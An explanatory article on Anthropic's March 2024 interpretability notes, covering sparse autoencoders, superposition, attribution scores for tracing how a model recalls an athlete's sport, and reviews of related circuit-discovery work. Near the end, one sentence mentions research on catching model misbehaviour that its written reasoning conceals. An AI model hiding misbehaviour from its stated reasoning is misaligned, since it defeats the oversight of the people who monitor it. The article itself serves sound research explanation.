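# Anthropic's March 2024 Circuits Updates on dictionary-learning features

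## What was in the March 2024 update, and what did it build on?

The March edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is a set of short research notes about the inner workings of language models. The notes come from the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team studies how a neural network arrives at its output by breaking the network into parts that a person can understand. It published the notes on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, on 21 March 2024, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a relay of the site's feed. In the April edition of *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team counted 17 members and guessed that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in this kind of work worldwide.

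The update has three parts. The first, by Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones, is about finding the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour, using the example of how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. In the second, Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Henighan withdrew some of the team's earlier advice on training its main tool, the sparse autoencoder. The third and longest, by Batson, Nicholas Turner, Chen and Adam Pearce, reviews research by other groups. A companion essay by Olah and Jermyn, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, had come out on the same site on 8 March. It argued that a field this young should take close inspection of examples as seriously as measurement.

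The team asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's brief, informal remarks about early experiments at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. The January, February and April editions open with the same request, so it describes the format rather than the March results in particular. The informality shows in how little detail some of the notes give. Batson, Chen and Jones say almost nothing about their model except that it has 18 layers, and Templeton and his co-authors leave the description of their new training changes to a later edition.

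### Transformers, neurons and superposition

The models in question are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one position to another, so something computed at a person's name can affect a prediction several words later. The MLP works on each position separately. It computes many neurons, each a weighted sum of the residual stream passed through a simple nonlinear function, and adds their combined result back to the stream. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

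Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The team's explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It assumes that a model represents each feature, or recognisable property of its input, as a direction in its activation space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions for the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store many more features than it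 has dimensions, though the features then interfere with each other. When one is on, anything that reads along an overlapping direction picks up a little of it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false signals.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks. They trained one to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them using a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

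How much of this carries over to real language models was, in their words, "very unclear". Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions also produce neurons with several meanings if they sit at an angle to the neurons, even without crowding. Their definition of superposition therefore ignores neurons and requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. The kind of decoder matters a lot. When two very sparse features are stored in one dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover almost all of the variance in each, while the best linear decoder recovers half.

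The March athlete experiment took place in the residual stream, where researchers also can't rely on individual coordinates because the architecture doesn't single them out. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the stream, and undoing it in the weights that read from it, would give a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. Researchers therefore have to find the meaningful directions some other way.

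### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model under study. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer list of feature activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ acts as a detector for one feature, and the matching entry of $b_e$ sets how strong the match must be before the feature switches on. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

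$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The full set of columns is the dictionary, hence the name dictionary learning for the training process, which adjusts all these numbers to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over the data. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of feature activation and so pushes most features to zero on any given token; $\lambda$ sets the price. Bricken and colleagues fixed the columns of $W_d$ at length one, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by making activations tiny and columns long. They also subtracted $b_d$ from $x$ before encoding, a step that Anthropic had dropped by April 2024. (A suitable change to $b_e$ absorbs the subtraction, so both versions can compute the same functions,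 though they may train differently.)

This invented example has six features and a three-number activation vector, $x = (3, 4, 2)$. To keep the arithmetic short, each detector equals its feature's direction, and every bias is zero except F's encoder bias, which is −1.

| Feature | Direction | Match with $x$ | After bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
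| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| E | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| F | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The decoder adds five times A to twice B and gets (3, 4, 2) back exactly. Two features out of six are active, so the L0 for this token is 2, and the penalty is $7\lambda$. F's match of 0.8 is interference that arises because F's direction overlaps with those of A and B, and F's bias removes it. An observer would have learned much less from the raw coordinates, because A, C and D all use the first one.

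In a trained SAE, the detectors and the directions differ. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar directions had detectors tilted further apart, which helps stop one feature from setting off the other. The L1 penalty also shrinks activations, an effect the example leaves out. If $a$ is the activation of A, the part of the loss that depends on it is $(5-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 5 - \lambda/2$, a little below the correct value of 5. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team attributed part of its SAEs' shortfall in performance to this shrinkage.

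The SAE learns its features without labels. People then give them names such as "Arabic script" after reading the passages on which each feature activates.

### What *Towards Monosemanticity* showed

For their October 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they considered the simplest language model they did not understand. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its neuron activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and did most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096. They also trained a second transformer, starting from different random weights, to see whether the same features would appear.

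The paper's most detailed case is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When the feature is barely active, the share drops to 25%. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron matched the feature. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The second transformer had a very similar feature, and the two features' activations correlated at 0.91. The paper includes similar analyses for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing data as text.

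Bricken and colleagues chose these cases because they were easy to check, so they also tested typical features. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14 without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a guess about it, and the median feature scored 12. The authors then had Claude describe each feature and use the description to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

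A control experiment showed that high automated scores don't prove a feature reflects something the model learned. The researchers shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. When Claude had to predict where features would fire, the median score was *higher* for the scrambled model, largely because many of its features fire on one particular token and are trivial to describe. Jermyn's ratings and the test on likely next tokens did favour the real model. Later work adds to the concern about scores. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that SAEs whose directions hardly move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The intervention on the Arabic feature is better evidence that a feature reflects the model. The SAE sees only the neuron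 activations during training, not their later effects, so a match between what turns a feature on and what the feature does to the output has to come from the model.

To test how much of the model the features covered, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. They then measured how much worse the model's predictions became, compared with removing the MLP's contribution altogether. The dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit, and a run with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They considered these percentages overestimates because a model with its MLP zeroed out is an especially poor baseline.

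Larger dictionaries also divided some features into more specific ones. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, while the one with 4,096 had three, one firing mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The authors called this feature splitting, and it led them to doubt that there is a "correct number" of features.

The larger doubt was whether these results would hold in a bigger model. In a one-layer transformer, a feature acts on the logits almost directly, so its effects are easy to see, and Bricken and colleagues conceded that this made their results less likely to generalise. They were somewhat reassured by parallel work from Cunningham and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which had found interpretable features in models with several layers. One of those features fires only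 on apostrophes, though not on all of them; others cover the apostrophes in words like "we'll" or "don't". Cost was a separate problem. An SAE with 100 features per neuron, on an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and Bricken and colleagues thought that training it might cost more than training the model itself.

### Where the team stood in January 2024

Within four months the team had a partial answer. In the January edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues described features from the MLP layers of an 8-layer transformer. Features in the last layer resembled those from the one-layer model in that they often fired on single tokens and predicted plausible next ones. Earlier layers held more abstract features, such as one for causes of death and one for descriptions of conflict between people. The researchers had looked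 for features that might bear on safety, so the list is far from a random sample. They compared their labels to a biologist's field notes.

Templeton and others reported in the same edition that they had applied the method to models with billions of parameters. Many of the features they found were multilingual, including one that fires on the idea of uniqueness in many languages, which is hard to explain as a mere response to particular tokens. But these were preliminary examples, without the ablations and blind ratings of the one-layer paper, and they did not show whether the model itself computes with such features. Elsewhere in the January notes, the team wrote that it repeatedly found interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found all of them.

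This left two practical questions, one of which was whether features could help explain a computation. Knowing that a feature fires on a concept does not show which later components read it, and in a deep model many layers lie between a feature and the output. In January the team was experimenting with an SAE variant that predicts a layer's output from its input, because its weights connect directly to the residual stream and make circuits easier to trace. The team could not yet say whether the resulting features were better or worse than ordinary ones. The March note on athletes used a standard SAE instead.

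The other question was how to train a large dictionary. Jermyn and Templeton reported in January that more than half of the features in a very large SAE could easily stop firing on any input, even when the team periodically reset these "dead" features during training. The computing power spent on dead features was wasted. In February, Templeton, Batson and Henighan blamed the L1 penalty for killing off features before they reached a useful direction. The three called this "a constant struggle when training sparse autoencoders".

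## How did the team trace a fact from a single sentence?

To find the parts of a model behind one behaviour, researchers usually write hundreds or thousands of prompts that trigger it, then ablate or patch the model's components one at a time on each prompt. In their March note for Anthropic, Batson, Chen and Jones wanted to skip most of this work. An SAE has already learned from a broad sample of text, so they hoped its dictionary would let them form good hypotheses from one sentence. They tried the idea on a problem that Google DeepMind had already studied with the slower method, in a series of posts called "Fact Finding".

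### The DeepMind study of 1,500 athletes

DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. (The March note lists tennis instead of American football, apparently by mistake.) Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then repeated the sentence for another athlete with the sport left blank. The team kept only athletes for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the correct sport, so the full model scores 100% by construction.

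Athletes suited the team because the separate tokens of a name usually don't settle the sport. Plenty of people are called Tim or Duncan, and the model has to combine the two before it can recall that Tim Duncan plays basketball. The team found that this happens in three stages:

1. In layers 0 and 1, attention heads copy the earlier parts of the name to its last token.
2. In layers 2 to 6, the MLPs look up the athlete. After this, a simple linear classifier can read the sport from the residual stream at the last name token.
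3. Later attention heads move the sport to the end of the sentence, where it raises the right logit. One head in layer 16 matters most, partly because the other important heads read its output.

To find those heads, the researchers replaced each component's output with its output on a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and measured the direct effect on the logits. They then replaced everything the model does at the name from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from the weights of the layer-16 head. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The same classifier was already about 90% accurate on the residual stream at layer 6, so the model had done most of the lookup by then.

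The lookup also depends little on attention. When the researchers also removed the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards, the simplified model scored 85% with a lookup that stopped at layer 6, and up to 94% with more MLP layers. The lookup worked fairly well even when the input was only a name, which suggests that the model recalls an athlete's sport whether or not anyone has asked about it.

### The attribution score

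Batson, Chen and Jones trained their SAE on the residual stream at layer 9, halfway through their 18-layer model. The dictionary had about 256 features for every dimension of the stream, the same ratio as the largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the SAE was trained on MLP neurons instead. Their example was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

Many features are active on the token " Jordan", and the researchers needed to know which ones push the model towards " basketball". They measured the output as a logit difference:

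$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{basketball}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{golf})$$

They then gave each feature $i$ an attribution score:

$$\mathrm{attr}_i = a_i \,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x \Delta)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector at layer 9 on " Jordan", $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction in the dictionary. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x \Delta$ is the rate at which the logit difference at the end of the sentence would change if the matching coordinate of $x$ changed slightly. The dot product of the gradient with $d_i$ is the rate of change along the feature's direction.

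The formula estimates what ablation would do. Switching feature $i$ off changes $x$ to $x - a_i d_i$. If the slope stayed constant along the way, $\Delta$ would fall by exactly $a_i (d_i \cdot \nabla_x \Delta)$. In a real model the slope can change, sometimes enough to make the estimate badly wrong, but the method takes very little compute. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient, and multiplication then gives every feature's score. Real ablation needs another forward pass for each feature.

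Two invented features show why the most active feature isn't necessarily the one that matters most. Each slope in the second-to-last column is the difference between the slopes for the two sports.

| Feature | Activation | Slope, basketball logit | Slope, golf logit | Slope, difference | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Sport in general | 8 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

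The general feature is much more active and adds about 4 to the basketball logit. But it adds nearly as much to the golf logit, so it barely changes the difference between the two. The researchers subtracted the golf logit to find the features that favor basketball in particular.

### Three athletes, a surname and some attention heads

On the Jordan prompt, one feature clearly ranked highest. It activates most strongly on passages containing words such as "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". The same procedure gave a baseball feature for Babe Ruth (its top passages mention the Dodgers and the Orioles) and a tennis feature for Serena Williams (its top passages mention the WTA, the women's tour).

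As with the Arabic feature in the one-layer model, what activates the basketball feature matches its effect on the output, as estimated from the gradient. This is evidence that the model uses the feature. The result also suggests that the model had finished looking up Jordan's sport by layer 9. The researchers didn't have to label any athletes to get a basketball detector, because the feature's encoder row and bias already form one. DeepMind had needed either a labelled training set or the weights of an attention head that it first had to find.

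Unexpectedly, several features that respond to the ends of names had high attribution for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. One of them fires on the second word of "Judas Priest", a heavy metal band. Batson, Chen and Jones guessed that the model associates tennis with "Serena" alone but needs the full names "Michael Jordan" and "Babe Ruth". To check, they replaced the surnames of a handful of athletes with "Smith". The model's answer got worse when the "Judas Priest" feature had high attribution on the athlete's real name, and didn't change when the feature had low attribution.

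This is the strongest result in Anthropic's note, because the features led to a prediction about behaviour that could have proved wrong. However, the prediction was tested on only a handful of names. Replacing a surname also changes much more than one feature, so the result shows that the feature indicates when the surname matters, but not that the surname affects behaviour through that feature. The result fits well with DeepMind's first stage, in which the model combines the tokens of a name before looking anything up.

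The last step was to find what reads the sport features. An attention head does two separable things: it chooses which positions to take information from, and it applies a fixed linear map, usually written $OV$, to what it finds there. If a head attends to a token where feature $i$ is active, its direct contribution to the logits from that feature is proportional to roughly

$$U\,\mathrm{norm}(OV d_i)$$

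where $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation step and $U$ is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The researchers looked for heads for which the basketball entry of this vector was much larger than the golf entry. They found many across many layers, with the top five in layers 11, 13 and 14. The words that these heads promoted most included "basket" and "NBA". Given the baseball feature, the same heads promoted baseball words, and given the tennis feature, tennis words. So they seem to form a general route for getting an athlete's sport out, much like the layer-16 head in Pythia.

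That calculation gives what a head would write if it attended to the name. DeepMind also examined where its heads attended, but the text of the March note gives no such check for the 18-layer model. It also reports no ablation of the top features or heads, no large sample of athletes and no complete circuit. The basketball feature is already present by layer 9, and the experiment doesn't explain how the MLPs got from "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball, which is the stage DeepMind cared about most. Batson, Chen and Jones presented the exercise as a way to "kickstart circuit analysis", and the evidence supports roughly that claim.

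### The same score on Claude 3 Sonnet

Two months later, the team ran the missing ablations on a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using a dictionary of about a million features. One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Reaching the answer, Sacramento, takes several steps: Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and Sacramento is California's capital. The researchers compared the logits for Sacramento and Albany, the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals.

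This time the team also switched off every active feature, one at a time. The five with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Ranking by attribution gave the same top five in a slightly different order. These features would have been hard to find by looking at the most active ones, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd.

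| Ranking | Top ten shared with ablation | Correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| By attribution | 8 of 10 | 0.81 |
| By activation | 3 of 10 | 0.12 |

The correlations come from only two prompts, this one and one about a man who says he wants to be alone. A second Bryant prompt is a useful control. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features, which had been near the top for the first prompt, now had little effect. This suggests that attribution doesn't simply pick out everything related to Kobe Bryant.

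Templeton and colleagues called the capital prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With other comparison tokens, the method found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, it found mostly features of the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. They suspected that the model did the relevant work on those prompts before or after the one layer they could inspect. The March experiment was also limited to one layer, and it was perhaps lucky that layer 9 fell after the lookup and before the extraction.

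### From lists of features to circuits

The obvious remedy is to put SAEs at many places in the model and also estimate the connections between features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) did this for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, with SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. It studied subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural.

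Marks and colleagues also measured how much of the behaviour a circuit explains by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value and checking how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Some of the nodes in these circuits are errors rather than features, because an SAE never rebuilds its input perfectly and the team kept the leftover error at each point as a separate node. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance, but removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The team limited the circuit they studied most closely to 86 nodes so that people could label them all, and it explained only 21% of the behaviour.

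Even incomplete circuits can be useful. In another experiment, the same researchers took a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses but trained on data in which gender revealed the profession. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Someone then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

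Anthropic followed this work with attribution graphs in 2025. These use cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. The transcoders are networks that imitate what the MLPs compute, and their features can write to several later layers. They are related to the SAE variant the team was trying in January 2024. One graph traces how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It links groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin", so it shows a sequence of steps, whereas the March note had a feature and a set of heads that could read it.

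### Do circuits need learned features at all?

The comparison with 1,500 neurons now looks unfair to neurons. Earlier comparisons, including the one by Marks and colleagues, used the word "neurons" for the coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than for the activations of the MLP's neurons. Those coordinates are no more special than the stream's own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B using the activations themselves, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. With a better way of computing gradients, about 200 neurons were enough for almost all of the model's performance, which made neurons comparable to SAE features. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

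Arora and colleagues then rebuilt the Dallas example in Llama. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same groups as Anthropic's features. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Altering one of the six groups, for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

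More recent work supports a similar view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a current open-weight model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Their colleague Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

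These results weaken the case for the dictionary much more than the case for attribution. On single inputs, Arora and colleagues score a neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, just as Batson, Chen and Jones scored a feature, though Arora and colleagues take the gradient from a version of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen. It's less clear that neurons could replace features in the second half of the March experiment. An attention head reads the sum of everything earlier layers have written to the residual stream, and a single neuron is likely to supply only part of the direction that represents basketball.

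With either choice of unit, a set of relevant features may not explain much. Someone who learns that a basketball feature is active on " Jordan" and that several heads turn it into the word "basketball" knows where the model stores the fact and how the model outputs it, but could not write down the procedure that produced it. For that, each link in the graph has to add to the explanation, and a link between two features with sensible labels can be just as opaque as a link between two neurons.

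The large laboratories have partly moved on from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from it to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Over the past year, the team had shifted its emphasis from breaking models into components to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

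The team still studies features. The May 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes a note on using features' connections to later parts of a model to predict which ones will steer its behaviour, and the June edition has a note on a new kind of SAE. In October, Anthropic published an improved version of its "Jacobian lens", which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. The lens uses gradients, as the March note did, but averages them over many positions and combines them into one linear map per layer.

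## What did the update say about other groups' work, and how does it bear on its own method?

The attribution score in the athlete note closely resembles a shortcut that other researchers were already using on attention heads and neurons. One of the papers the update's reviewers chose examines where that shortcut fails. The others cover how models react to ablation, how a small transformer follows a board game, and how much a single layer could compute in superposition.

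### Replacing a thousand runs with one gradient

Activation patching starts with two prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and the same text with Beijing and China. The researcher stores the model's activations on the Beijing prompt, then reruns the Barcelona prompt, replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If "Spain" becomes less likely, the component matters to that prediction. Each component needs its own run, and the same neuron at a different token position counts as a separate component. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, therefore has 2.7 billion candidates to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

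Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{Beijing}} - n_{\text{Barcelona}}) \cdot \nabla_n \mathcal{L}$$

Here $n$ is a component's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log probability of "Spain". The gradient is taken on the Barcelona run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to apply the formula to every component. If the replacement activation is zero, the formula gives the athlete note's score with the sign reversed.

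Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common ways for this estimate to miss an important component. One occurs in attention, where a head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each token it can read from, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose a head can read from two tokens and scores the first one 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Patching the key lowers the difference by 8, to −2, and the weight drops to 0.12. But the softmax curve is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient for the rest of the model fixes this, and takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

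The other problem is that a neuron's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. A neuron might add 5 units to the output directly and remove 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.05, a tenth of the correct value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They call this step GradDrop, and they call the method with both fixes AtP\*.

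The researchers tested AtP\* on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, using real activation patching as the ground truth. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects, including the passes used to check each candidate with a real patch. On Pythia-12B, plain attribution patching beat the other shortcuts they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it. The softmax fix produced most of the gain for attention components on the Barcelona prompt. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differ from prompt to prompt.

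A false alarm does little harm in this procedure, because actually patching the component reveals the error, but a component with a wrongly low score may never get checked. The athlete note could have this problem because it used one sentence per athlete and reported no ablations. The softmax fix would help only partly, because it applies to queries and keys themselves, while a layer-9 feature affects later queries and keys through the residual stream. SAEs have an advantage here because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, so few features are active on a given token that patching all of them may be feasible. Anthropic's team did roughly this two months later, when it checked its attribution scores in Claude 3 Sonnet.

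### When the model makes up for an ablation

Real ablations can mislead too, because later parts of the model sometimes compensate for the missing component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by comparing an attention head's direct effect with how far the correct next token's logit falls when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head's output adds directly to that logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3.

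The researchers ablated attention heads one at a time in several families of models, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was highest. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the ablation improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, the normalisation step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. In a simplified example, the stream has 6 units pointing towards the correct token and 4 at right angles to that direction. An ablation removes 3 of the 6 units pointing towards the correct token.

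| | Towards the token | Across | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 6 | 4 | 7.21 | 0.83 |
| After, with the scale held fixed | 3 | 4 | 7.21 | 0.42 |
| After, with the scale recomputed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |

Normalisation divides the shorter stream by a smaller number, so everything left in it has a larger effect. This offsets 44% of the expected loss here, although no later head or neuron has changed what it does.

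The reviewers reported that LayerNorm explains about 30% of the self-repair on those top 2% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda use similar wording in places, but they measured the repair due to LayerNorm as a share of the head's *direct effect*. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% and got an average of around 30% across many layers. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

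They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron restored at least 10% of the lost effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Anthropic's reviewers concluded that at least some self-repair is a by-product of LayerNorm, which may be there for other reasons, and that training did not directly reward it.

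Rushing and Nanda think that lists of important components mostly still hold despite this, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large error in their scores seldom changes the list. The result is more of a problem for the second half of the athlete note, where Batson, Chen and Jones picked out attention heads by calculating each head's direct effect on the logits. For many heads, that number differs a lot from the effect of removing the head.

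*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later found compensation in ordinary runs as well. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averages about −0.2, whereas unrelated contributions would give roughly zero. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

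Their explanation, which they did not test directly, is that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer, using more context, removes the wrong ones. If it is right, an SAE trained at one point in the stream, as in the athlete note, mixes lasting features with candidates that are about to be removed. The attribution score partly accounts for this because its gradient passes through the later layers, so a feature that those layers erase should usually get a low score. A label based on the texts where a feature fires does not take the later layers into account.

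### Othello in six layers

The athlete note had features at only one layer. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) tried to connect features across a whole model, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model has 6 layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained a separate SAE with 1,024 features on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. They found features representing the latest move, the owner of a square, empty squares and legal moves, which covers every type that earlier researchers had found with labelled data.

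To explain why a feature fires, they multiply the earlier features through the model's weights. They fix the attention weights, and how far each MLP neuron is switched on, at their values for the game being analyzed. The remaining computation is linear, so they can split it into one contribution per earlier feature without patching. On 180 MLP features, the top five contributors found this way overlapped fairly well with the top five found by patching (the shared features made up 68% of the combined list on average).

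In Othello, a player flips opposing discs by trapping them in a straight line between two of the player's own. In one game, White holds d-2, Black holds c-3, and White plays b-4, flipping c-3 along the diagonal. A feature in the model's second MLP represents that c-3 now belongs to White. Its three largest contributors are features for the pieces played at d-2, c-3 and b-4, and He and colleagues describe the MLP as an AND gate on the three. (Anthropic's summary gives the middle square as c-2, which isn't on the line.) The description fits the rules, but three large contributions in one game can't establish that the MLP computes an AND. The output feature would also have to stay off in games where any one of the three is missing.

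The reviewers mainly objected that the dictionaries were not sparse enough. Depending on the SAE, 60 to 100 features are active on average in a space of only 128 dimensions. Any 128 independent directions can rebuild every vector in such a space, so an almost perfect reconstruction from 100 directions is weak evidence that they are the right ones. In the reviewers' experience, features in such dictionaries tend to have several meanings when they fire weakly. They suggested sparser dictionaries and the kind of checks that Bricken and colleagues ran on the Arabic feature.

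He and his colleagues largely concede the point. They think their sparsity penalty was too small, and about 75% of the features in each dictionary never fired in their sample. That leaves roughly 256 working features, of which a quarter or more are active at once. The game may partly explain why so many are active, since many facts are true at once on a full board.

### Long games and shallow networks

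The reviewers also wondered how the model of He and colleagues tracks the board with so few layers. A 6-layer transformer can perform only about 12 steps in sequence, one for each attention layer and MLP, while a game can last 60 moves. That is too few steps to play through a long game in order, yet the model gets 99.5% of its moves right, so it must use a different algorithm.

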